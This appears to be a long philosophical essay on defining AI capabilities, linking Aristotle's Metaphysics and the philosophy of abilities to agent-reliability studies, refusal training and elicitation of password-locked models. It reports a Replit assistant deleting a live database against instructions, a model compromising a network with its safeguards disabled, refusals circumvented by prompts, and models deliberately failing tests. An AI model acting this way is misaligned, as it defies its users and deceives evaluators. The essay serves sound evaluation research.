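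Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two further conditions: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Disabling the safeguards removes an obstacle to using a skill, much as turning on a light lets Kevin use his. The missing defenders and the head start make the task itself easier, so success does not show that the model could break into a defended network from outside. The test supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably compromise a network like this one under these conditions, but it is weak evidence about what a customer could do with the public version.

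Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's generic ability from its deployment-specific ability, which is what it can do in the setting where people use it. They imagine a model behind a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it. The model keeps its generic ability to produce such answers but lacks the deployment-specific ability. Real filters are imperfect, so a safety evaluator still needs to know about the generic ability.

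The 12 successes also show that best performance and dependable performance can coincide. The model was highly consistent under the favourable conditions the Institute used, but it is uncertain how consistent it would be under other conditions.

### What users are owed

Most people who give work to an AI agent cannot search for its best settings and may get only one attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that average success rates tell these users too little. They mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent that always fails on the same known tasks is easier to manage than one that fails as often but unpredictably, and a formatting mistake is less serious than a deleted file.

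"Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability" divides reliability into four parts and measures them with 12 metrics, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

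Their measure of consistent outcomes is simple. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

Five successes in five runs give a task a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The overall score is the average across all tasks. Two agents that each succeed in 60 per cent of their runs can score very differently. One that always completes the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four scores 1, while one that completes each task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so consistency alone doesn't show whether an agent works well.

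Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, leaving out 24 in which earlier research had found errors. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and also tested five paraphrases of each task. In separate runs, they introduced tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent.

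The models became much more accurate over the 24 months, but their reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. They also handled broken tools better than reworded requests, a weakness that matters in an assistant because customers rarely use the same words. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task.

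Rabanser and colleagues used one set of scaffolding for each benchmark and accept that another might give different results. The newest models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may not describe current agents. The study still shows that accuracy and dependability can improve at different speeds, which a single success rate would not have shown.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) approaches the same question through paid work. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the work a human professional produced. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. The team kept 230 projects private for testing so that developers could not train models on them.

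An agent receives the brief and files, along with a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Their test therefore requires capacity in the strong sense, since an agent that makes a clumsy logo gets no credit for having made one.

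In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So a model that broke into the Institute's hardest network in every completed run failed to satisfy the imagined client on roughly four projects in five. *Behold Mythos!* lists five effort levels for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, from low to max, with high in the middle. High is the default for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the 41.3 per cent is closer to the model's ordinary performance than to its best.

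The index still measures only part of what a client needs to know. A rate of 41.3 per cent could mean that Fable 5.2 always completes about two-fifths of the projects and never the rest, or that every project has a 41.3 per cent chance of success. In the first case a client could learn which jobs to give it, but in the second the client would have to check every piece of work. The projects also exclude work that involves talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelancers' jobs.

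### Does dependability measure capacity or exercise?

A defender of the orthodox analysis can object that these studies confuse having a capacity with exercising it. When an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, the two failures may come from the scaffolding or the wording of the task. Concluding that the agent cannot do the task would repeat the Megarians' mistake. Different scaffolding might produce five successes in five, just as better light might prevent Kevin's errors.

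The objection applies to some conclusions researchers draw. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the 2.5 per cent result showed that most valuable remote work was "far beyond" the capabilities of the agents they tested. The result shows that the agents, as the team had set them up, did not complete most of the work. Such a low score makes a lack of capacity likely but does not prove it. The much higher score in 2026 does not settle the matter either, because it belongs to a different model.

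*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) goes further and defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. It sensibly does not infer a lack of capability from one failed question, which may be ambiguous or marked incorrectly. But by this definition, a skill that the model never shows under the tested conditions is not a capability, so we could not describe a better prompt as revealing a capability the model already had.

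Rabanser and colleagues avoid the confusion by treating reliability as a property of behaviour, independent of raw capability. A highly capable system may therefore be unreliable, and a less capable one may be very reliable at the limited work it can do. They aim to measure the exercise of a capability because that is what affects users. An airline passenger, for example, cares little whether a booking agent could have issued the correct refund under a better prompt.

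Some of their measurements are also evidence about capacity. An agent might be able to process "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". Understanding ordinary variations in wording is part of dealing with customers well, as reading different typefaces is part of being able to read, so this failure is unlike Kevin's in poor light. An agent that needs one exact phrase may have the weak capacity for customer service, or a strong capacity for some narrower task, but it lacks the strong capacity for the whole job. A server fault that interrupts an otherwise competent agent is not evidence that the agent lacks that capacity.

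### Which sense matters for which decision

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do under conditions a malicious user could create. A model can be dangerous even if it has a capacity only in the weak sense. If it writes one working attack program in 100 attempts, and the attacker can test all 100 in private with little effort, the 99 failures offer little protection. Harding and Sharadin likewise allow the reliability threshold to vary with the capability, since some harmful outputs may be a concern even if the model produces them in only one situation.

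Other attackers need the model to have the strong capacity. An amateur following instructions for a dangerous chemical process may be unable to tell a correct set from 99 wrong ones, and each mistake could be expensive or attract attention. A model that is right once in 100 attempts is much less useful to that attacker. A developer is safest ruling out even the weak capacity, because a model that lacks it also lacks the strong one. If the developer shows only that the model does the task badly, an attacker who needs only the weak capacity could still use it.

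A company choosing an agent to issue refunds unattended needs one that has the strong capacity and exercises it under the company's own prompts, tools and workload. At 1,000 requests a day, an agent with a 90 per cent success rate makes about 100 mistakes, and no one catches them before the refunds go out. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent of this kind may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". A programmer who reviews every suggestion can accept a much lower success rate, if checking a suggestion takes less time than writing the code.

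## Is a capability what a model reliably does when it tries?

A model can pass or fail a task without trying to do it, so its result may not show what it can do. For example, a model that refuses to write a scam email may still be able to write a good one, and a model that copies the right answer from its prompt may not be able to work it out. One response is to define a capability as whatever a model reliably does when it tries. Of the modern accounts, this is the closest to Aristotle's "as intended", but it needs a definition of trying that applies to a language model.

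### Desire and choice in *Metaphysics* Theta 5

In the fifth chapter of Theta, Aristotle divides capacities into rational and non-rational ones. A non-rational capacity has one kind of effect and acts whenever its owner meets a suitable object in the right way. If fire touches oily material, for example, the material must burn. Rational capacities belong only to living things and can have opposite effects. Earlier in Theta, Aristotle gives the example of medical knowledge, which enables a doctor both to cure a patient and to make him ill.

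If rational capacities acted as automatically as fire, the doctor would have to cure the patient and make him ill at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that something else must determine which effect occurs, and he identifies it as desire or choice (*prohairesis*, the word behind "as intended" in Delta). When an animal decisively desires one of two things and is in the circumstances in which it has the capacity, it must do that thing.

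Choice has a different role in the two passages. In Delta, a man who stammers through a toast falls short because he doesn't speak as he intended, while in Theta 5 his choice decides whether he speaks at all. The stammering man chooses to speak and does speak, so he fits the description in Theta 5 even though he has only the weak capacity. Succeeding when one tries therefore shows the strong capacity only if success means doing the thing well.

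Aristotle also says that the description of a capacity need not add "if nothing external prevents it", because a capacity is for acting under certain conditions, and those conditions already exclude hindrances. The builder's art is a capacity to build when he has materials and nobody is holding his arms. One sentence in the passage seems to go further, saying that a thing has the capacity when the object is present and in a certain state. Taken strictly, this would mean that a builder loses his art whenever he runs out of bricks, which is nearly what the Megarians thought. It fits the rest of Theta better to treat bricks as something the art is a capacity to use, so that the builder keeps the art when he has none.

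Language models do not fit neatly into either class. Given some text, a model computes its scores as automatically as fire burns oil. But it can use the same grasp of arithmetic to produce a correct total or a plausible wrong one, much as a doctor can use medicine to heal or harm. The user's prompt largely determines which it produces, a role Aristotle gives to choice. To define ability by trying, we have to identify something in the model, or in its behaviour, that counts as trying.

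### The conditional analysis and its counterexamples

Modern philosophers turned a claim like Aristotle's into a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls it the conditional analysis and discusses it in roughly this form, for any person P and action X:

P can do X if and only if P would do X if P tried to do X.

Aristotle says only that someone with the capacity will act when he decisively wants to and the conditions are right. The conditional analysis adds the converse, that anyone who would succeed by trying has the ability. G. E. Moore defended a version in 1912 as part of an argument about free will. On his view, a man who stayed at home was able to go out if he would have gone out had he chosen to. That conditional may be true even if earlier events determined that he would stay at home.

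The philosopher Keith Lehrer attacked the converse in 1968. He imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one if he chose to, but the aversion makes him unable to choose to. Vetter and Jaster discuss a similar case in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), in which a woman called Betty is in a coma. She would raise her arm if she tried, because she could try only if she were awake.

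Vetter and Jaster then suppose that the coma prevents Betty from having any thoughts but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one thought to the next. If something started the process, she would add 279 and 315 correctly. They think that in an important sense she still cannot do the sum, because someone with an ability must be able to initiate the action. A language model waiting for a request is similar, since its machinery is intact but nothing has started it. But nobody expects a model to start itself, and a user can start it at any time, so this inability matters much less for a model than for Betty.

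In other counterexamples, people try and fail despite having the ability. When a good golfer misses an easy putt, the conditional is false of her on that occasion, but she can hole putts like that one. Similarly, a gymnast doesn't lose the ability to do a handstand by stepping on to a rocking boat.

A defender of the analysis can answer by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racket, she also has the specific ability, because nothing she needs is missing. On this defence, the golfer had the general ability to hole the putt but lacked the specific ability at that moment. Vetter and Jaster point out that this implies nobody who tries and fails had the specific ability to succeed. If a coin slips from a woman's fingers as she tries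 to pick it up, we would have to say she was unable to pick it up.

Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, adds that "general" can also refer to the range of conditions in which someone can use an ability. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while he listens to one particular song, whereas Margot can do it with any music. Both keep the ability when no music is playing, so both abilities are general in the tennis player's sense, but Marvin can use his in far fewer conditions. Like Marvin, a model that needs one exact prompt keeps its ability when nobody is using that prompt, but a user who doesn't know the prompt can't benefit from the ability.

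Philosophers also distinguish simple from intentional ability, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Alfred Mele. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because she did, but not the intentional ability, because she had no control over how the die fell. Control comes in degrees, and philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires.

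Simple ability and intentional ability do not match Aristotle's weak and strong senses. The stammering speaker controls whether he speaks and roughly what he says, so he has an intentional ability to speak, although he speaks badly. Simple ability is weaker still, closer to the bare possibility that Aristotle separates from capacity. A model that picks the right one of two options at random has shown only simple ability.

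### Jaster's success rate

In *Agents’ Abilities* (2020), Jaster keeps the link between intention and success but replaces the single conditional with a proportion. A person has the ability to do something if she does it in a high enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this share the modal success rate:

success rate = (relevant situations in which she intends to do it and does it) / (relevant situations in which she intends to do it)

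A golfer who would hole 95 out of 100 such putts has the ability, even though she missed today. Her record of past putts is evidence of that rate but can differ from it, since a beginner might have holed the only two putts she ever attempted.

The fraction also explains Betty's case. If we consider only situations in which she is in a coma, there are none in which she intends to raise her arm. The denominator is zero, so there is no success rate, and she lacks the ability. If we are asking whether her arm works, we include situations in which she is awake, and then she has the ability. General and specific abilities also differ in which situations we include. For the tennis player's specific ability, we include only situations in which she has no racket, while for her general ability we also include those in which she has one.

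The share of attempts that must succeed depends on the ability and on why someone is asking. Vetter and Jaster mention Usain Bolt, who can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds although he nearly always fails when he tries. An ordinary claim that someone can swim requires a much higher success rate.

Jaster allows for quality as well as frequency. Two pianists may both get through a piece every time, one beautifully and the other badly. In a simplified model, Jaster combines reliability *R*, the share of situations in which the person performs at all, with achievement *Q*, the average quality of the performances on a scale from 0 to 1:

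overall rate = *m* × *R* + *n* × *Q*

The weights *m* and *n* depend on what matters in the context. Suppose a pianist finishes the piece in eight situations out of ten, four times perfectly (a quality of 1) and four times passably (0.5). The two failures count as 0, so *R* is 0.8 and *Q* is 0.6. With equal weights of 0.5, the overall rate is 0.7. *R* is closer to Aristotle's idea of merely doing something, and *Q* is closer to his idea of doing it well, but the formula on its own lets a high value of one make up for a low value of the other.

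Some abilities don't depend on intention. People digest food without intending to, and a practised reader reads a street sign without meaning to. For these abilities, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger, such as food in the stomach or a sign in view, to which the behaviour is a successful response. For a language model, a request can serve as the trigger, so nobody has to decide whether the model intends anything. But this version would count every refused request as a failure, and a model trained to refuse requests for scam emails would then appear unable to write them.

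### Harding and Sharadin's definition of trying

The 2025 position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* criticizes evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining the term. Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that retains the idea of trying but applies to systems they do not treat as agents. They want the definition to treat more reliable success as stronger evidence of a capability, separate competence from performance, and not count success by coincidence.

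The orthodox analysis, which defines a capability by the conditions under which a model reliably succeeds, meets the first two requirements but not the third. Kevin, the Ming vase expert, might sort a collection perfectly because he had memorised which vases were forgeries, or because he was picking out the vases in worst condition, which happened to be the forged ones. Either way, he would be right about every vase in the collection without being able to detect forgeries in general.

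A user can create such a coincidence with the prompt: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would have given the same answer to any other question. If the user instead tells the model to answer the same question with a random number between 50 and 60, a model that follows the instruction will be right about one time in ten, again without adding.

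Researchers have found similar coincidences in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it uses the same words as the premise. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" use the same words, but neither follows from the other. When researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's scores dropped. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

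Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such an output "trying", but say that their account doesn't depend on the word and that this notion is thinner than the one philosophers use for people, which often involves the will.

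To find out whether an output is directed at a task, they change the input and see what happens. The output must meet two conditions:

- it changes when the tester makes a change that is relevant to the task
- it stays the same when the tester makes a change that is irrelevant to the task

Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should remain 57 when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told always to output 57 fails the first condition, because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers. A model told to pick a random number fails the second, because its answer may change when the tester rewords the question. A model can meet both conditions and still give a wrong answer, so trying to add doesn't guarantee success.

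An evaluator using this method would first choose a test for whether the model is trying. She would then give the model many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that failed the test, and calculate the success rate of the rest for each set of conditions. If the rate was high enough under any of them, she would conclude that the model had the capability.

### Does the test identify trying?

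The test works well for the cases Harding and Sharadin designed it for. It exposes copied answers, memorised answers and shortcuts without requiring anyone to settle whether a model has desires. This is an advantage because it is hard to tell what a model wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers can usually assume an animal's drives include feeding and fleeing, whereas the drives of language models, if they have any, are disputed. Researchers also cannot easily check what a model says against what it does when it only converses, because there is no clear line between the two.

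Taken literally, though, the conditions are too strict. If the tester changes "23 + 34" to "24 + 33", she has changed the problem, but a perfect adder will still answer 57. A relevant change must therefore be one that should alter the answer. The second condition is also too strict for longer outputs, since a model asked twice to summarize the same report will probably word the summary differently each time. The tester has to compare what the summaries contain, which requires her to already have an idea of what a good summary would include.

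Models that try but fail erratically pose a harder problem. Suppose a model answers 100 addition questions. It gets 20 right, and these answers stay the same when the tester rewords the questions. It gets 10 wrong in a consistent way, perhaps because it always fails to carry a digit. The other 70 answers are wrong and change with the wording. The model's score is 20 per cent. But the 70 unstable answers fail the second condition, so the evaluator discards them as cases in which the model was not trying, and the success rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. This method therefore excludes more failures when a model's wrong answers are more sensitive to wording.

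Harding and Sharadin offer a partial safeguard: the evidence is weaker when the evaluator has discarded many outputs, and she should be wary if the model tries on only a narrow range of queries. This would stop her from trusting the 67 per cent, but would not lead her to the more natural conclusion that the model adds badly. She could do better by checking whether the model's answers generally vary with the numbers it is asked to add. A model whose wrong totals are usually within a few units of the right one is probably attempting the sum, however unstable its answers are.

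They also admit that behaviour may not be enough. Changing the input cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the tester has almost nothing to vary for the second condition. The best explanation of an output may also depend on the model's internal computations, so researchers may have to examine those.

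Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, to find its way to a goal square on grids containing walls. They then reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which kept the task equally difficult. Because reflecting a grid can turn a correct move left into a correct move right, they compared how well the model did instead of requiring identical moves, and found no significant differences. They could also recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

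The model could still be distracted. In some grids, the researchers left a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the best route took it towards the key, although it reached the goal in nearly 99 per cent of runs. The useless key was irrelevant to the goal but altered the model's behaviour, so on a strict reading these runs would not count as attempts to reach the goal. More plausibly, the model was trying to reach the goal and the key sometimes distracted it.

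Effort varies too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the capabilities it has. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate instrument. It could improve its estimates by measuring each block several times. The researchers tested separately how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, and used the result to predict how tall its towers would be if it applied this skill fully. Their measure is

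goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

If random choices would produce towers averaging 15 centimetres and full use of the model's skill would produce 18, the model scores 2/3 when its towers actually average 17. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 by using all the skill it has.

Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 did not fully use their capabilities on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Current models may behave differently, but the result shows that a yes-or-no test of trying can miss something. A model that measures each block once is directed at building a tall tower, since it would build a different tower if the blocks were different, yet it could do better with the skills it has. Aristotle's condition is stricter, because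 he requires the animal to desire the thing *decisively*. Too little effort is only one possible explanation of the shortfall, though. Remembering to keep measuring while planning a tower may itself be a skill that the models lacked.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Refusals often read "I can't help with that", which looks like a statement of inability. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the capability in place. The training changes the weights relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts get around it. In their terms, the model still succeeds when it tries but tries much less often.

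The conditional analysis is at its most useful here, because it separates two quantities that an overall score combines. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for a scam email. It refuses 90 and attempts 10, and 9 of the 10 are convincing. Its overall success rate is

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09,

or 9 per cent. The 0.90 is its success rate when it tries. The 0.10 is its tendency to try, which Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators should also report. It is an example of what *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a propensity, a systematic tendency to produce a certain kind of behaviour. Retraining that cut the tendency to 0.01 would make the model much less likely to help a casual user, but it would not affect someone who knew a prompt that got around the refusals.

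The ten requests the model accepted may have been the mildest, so its 90 per cent success rate on them is weak evidence of how well it would write the emails it refused. The AI Security Institute avoided this problem in its network test by disabling the models' safeguards, so that refusals did not determine which cases were counted.

Harding and Sharadin also consider a model trained so well that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, just as Lehrer's imagined man would take the red sweet if he chose to. A related problem arises with models that know nothing about a task. A program that answers "OK" to everything never tries to add, so an evaluator could not disprove the claim that it would succeed if it tried.

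Jaster's fraction deals with both cases, since it gives no success rate where there are no attempts. Harding and Sharadin mention another repair, from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. On this account, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces some text that counts as doing it. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability to produce hate speech, because the probability would be negligible under every prompt. The probability is never exactly zero, so the evaluator still has to decide how low it must be for the action to count as unavailable.

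Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may also fail a test deliberately because failing serves one of its goals. Its low score would then be poor evidence of what it can do.

### Misread tasks

A model that misunderstands a request may do the wrong task well. Suppose a tester gives a model five invoices and asks for "the total", and it answers 5. The answer stays the same when she changes the amounts, but becomes 6 when she adds another invoice. The model was correctly counting the invoices. Its answer doesn't show whether it can add up the amounts, so Harding and Sharadin's method rightly discards it. The tester can then reword the request to find out whether the model can add them up.

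Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why different prompts help. A few solved examples make the model more likely to try a task because, among other things, they show it which task to attempt. Asking it to write out its working makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Model A, which totalled invoices correctly once it wrote out every line, seems to have needed the second kind of help, since it already attempted totals by default.

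Researchers can sometimes detect a capability without changing the prompt, even when the model misreads the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format. The model may still assign a higher probability to the story's correct ending than to the incorrect one, which is evidence that it has the competence. The same work warns that comparisons with people can be unfair, because people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets only the question.

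Whether a misreading excuses a failure depends on the capability being tested. A person who misheard an addition question would get another chance, because understanding the phrase "the total" is not part of addition. But it is part of bookkeeping, since clients won't always phrase their requests carefully. If a model repeatedly counts invoices when clients ask for the total, the tester may conclude that it can add but cannot do a bookkeeper's job. If she discarded every misreading as a case of not trying, she would miss that it cannot do the job.

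## Does elicitation reveal a capacity or create one?

A tester who raises a model's score may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters for safety because, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and computing, whereas teaching an absent one takes much more information. Scores alone can't distinguish these cases, since models with and without the latent skill can start from the same default score and improve with training.

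### Bricks, earth and people who know grammar

In the seventh chapter of Theta, Aristotle asks when one thing is potentially another. Earth is not potentially a man, and even seed is not, because it must first enter another body and change there. Materials are potentially a house if nothing in them prevents them from becoming one and nothing "must be added or taken away or changed". Earth is not potentially a statue, because it must first become bronze.

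A builder has to move the bricks, so the test must allow something to be done to the materials. Stephen Menn, in *The Aim and the Argument of Aristotle's Metaphysics*, connects the test with the account of rational capacities in Theta 5. On his reading, materials are potentially a house when a builder's decision to build is enough to produce one, provided nothing outside interferes. Menn also points out that this relation is not transitive. Earth is potentially bronze and bronze is potentially a statue, but earth is not potentially a statue. Likewise, if a year of training would teach a model to play chess well when asked, it does not follow that the untrained model can play chess well.

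In *On the Soul*, Aristotle draws a different distinction, using three senses of "knower". Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are the kind of thing that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in the second sense, because he can use his knowledge at will if nothing external stops him. Someone who is now recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the third and fullest sense. Instruction takes a person from the first condition to the second, through repeated changes from one state to its opposite. He goes from the second to the third only by starting to use what he knows, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to call a builder "altered" when he builds.

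Scholars disagree about whether to count learning as an ordinary alteration. Bowin (2011), in *Aristotle on Various Types of Alteration in De Anima II 5*, reports that Myles Burnyeat counts it as one if we think of it as replacing ignorance, but not if we think of it as developing a potential the learner keeps. Bowin himself classifies it as the acquisition of a natural disposition, which he does not consider an ordinary alteration. On either view, the pupil, unlike a stone, can already learn, so even if teaching creates a capacity, it builds on an earlier one.

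### Which distinction fits elicitation better?

The passage on grammar raises the same question as elicitation. Model A, which totalled invoices correctly once someone told it to write out every line, resembles a person who knows grammar but isn't using it. The weak and strong senses describe how well a model can do something, but not how it gained that ability. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40 to 70 per cent, we can use these senses to say that it now does the task better, but not to say whether the training taught it anything.

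The comparison is open to three objections. A model that fails by default usually gives a bad answer rather than no answer, like a grammarian who writes an ungrammatical letter, and the passage doesn't discuss that case. The grammarian can also use his knowledge when he likes, while a model needs someone to prompt it. Finally, Aristotle's example has only two stages before use, not having learned and having learned, whereas a model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time seems to have learned something but not enough. The weak and strong senses describe that model more naturally.

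These objections show that the distinction in *On the Soul* is not enough on its own, but it is still the better guide to whether a model had a skill before it was tested. How good the skill is remains a separate question. A model may have learned to do something badly and then not do it at all under its default prompt. A better prompt would then reveal a capacity, but only a weak one.

### Prompts, worked examples and tools

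A clearer prompt is the easiest case. It leaves the weights alone and tells the model what the tester wants, much as a builder's decision to build starts the work. The model already had the capacity by both of Aristotle's tests, provided the prompt doesn't supply it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) illustrates this condition with translation from French. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary effectively provides the capability.

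Worked examples are harder to classify because they can either reveal a capacity or create one. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One solved example shows the model which kind of answer to give. If there were eight equally likely readings of the task, an example that ruled out seven would remove log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty without teaching any arithmetic. But fifty translated sentences from an invented language would teach the model words it could not have known. In both cases the tester has added text to the prompt, so Theta 7 gives no clear answer until we know what the text contains. A tester can check whether the model already had the capacity by asking about something the examples leave out. If the model correctly translates words that appear in none of the fifty sentences and can't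 be worked out from them, it must have known them already.

A model that can't multiply twelve-digit numbers on its own may do so perfectly with a calculator, but then the model and calculator together are ready for the job, like a complete set of building materials. Yet a builder needs a hammer, and the hammer doesn't give him his skill. How much of the task the tool does seems to matter. A calculator contributes little when the model has to read a long contract, find the relevant figures and decide which to multiply, but it does nearly everything when the task is only to multiply two numbers. Aristotle's tests don't settle where between these cases a tool stops serving a skill and starts replacing it, so a tester should report whether a result belongs to the model alone or to the model with its tools.

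### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a strict reading of Theta 7 would count even one training example as a sign that the model wasn't ready. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this kind of case with models whose skills they knew in advance. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill by further training without the password.

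On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a whole solution. The programming test drew on 3,837 problems, and one solved problem can't contain the knowledge needed for the rest, so that knowledge must already have been in the model.

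The skills also came back on problems unlike the demonstrations. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems from one area or difficulty level, its performance recovered on the others. Demonstrations in one subject could also unlock skills that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself but often fell far short of what they could do with the password.

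The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. This recovered most of the programming skill if the locked model already performed well enough without the password. It did much worse on mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the model so rarely produced a correct solution that there was little to reinforce. The model still had the skill, since the password still unlocked it. A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capacity, even when the tester can change the weights.

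A lock is also awkward for Theta 7, where materials with an internal hindrance are not yet potentially a house, because the lock is inside the model and prevents the skill from showing. But the password gets round the lock without changing any weights, so whether anything "must be taken away" depends on whether the tester may use the password. It is easier to say, following *On the Soul*, that the model has learned to program and isn't using what it learned, although Aristotle mentions only external hindrances there.

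Skills that stay hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover than skills locked at the end of training, because fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that applied invented functions to short strings of digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

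*The Elicitation Game* tried a wider range of methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which proved harder to unlock. Many methods worked on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and combining them helped. But on programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals revealed the circuit-broken models' hidden skills, according to the paper's summary. A tester using only prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't program.

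### How much did the training examples contribute?

The argument from one demonstration works because so little information produced so large an improvement. Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Just before the model trains on each example, the tester records how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own probabilities. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one it is sure of costs nothing. After training, the tester measures the average cost of correct answers to new questions. The excess description length is

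EDL = Σᵢ (*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the cost of the *i*th training answer just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average cost of a new answer once training is over.

Suppose encoding four training answers with a model takes 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and encoding new answers after training takes 0.5 bits on average. The EDL is 2.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 3 bits. Another model might need 1,000 examples, averaging 2 bits each, to reach the same final average of 0.5 bits. Its EDL would be 1,500 bits, so it took 500 times as much information from its training data. This suggests that training drew on a skill the first model already had, but taught the skill to the second.

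The two cases should also respond differently to more data. When a model already has the skill, each further example contributes less than the last. When it has to learn the skill, each example may at first contribute more than the last, since the model may need examples of most parts of a task before it can make sense of the whole. *Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on several families of models, finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level.

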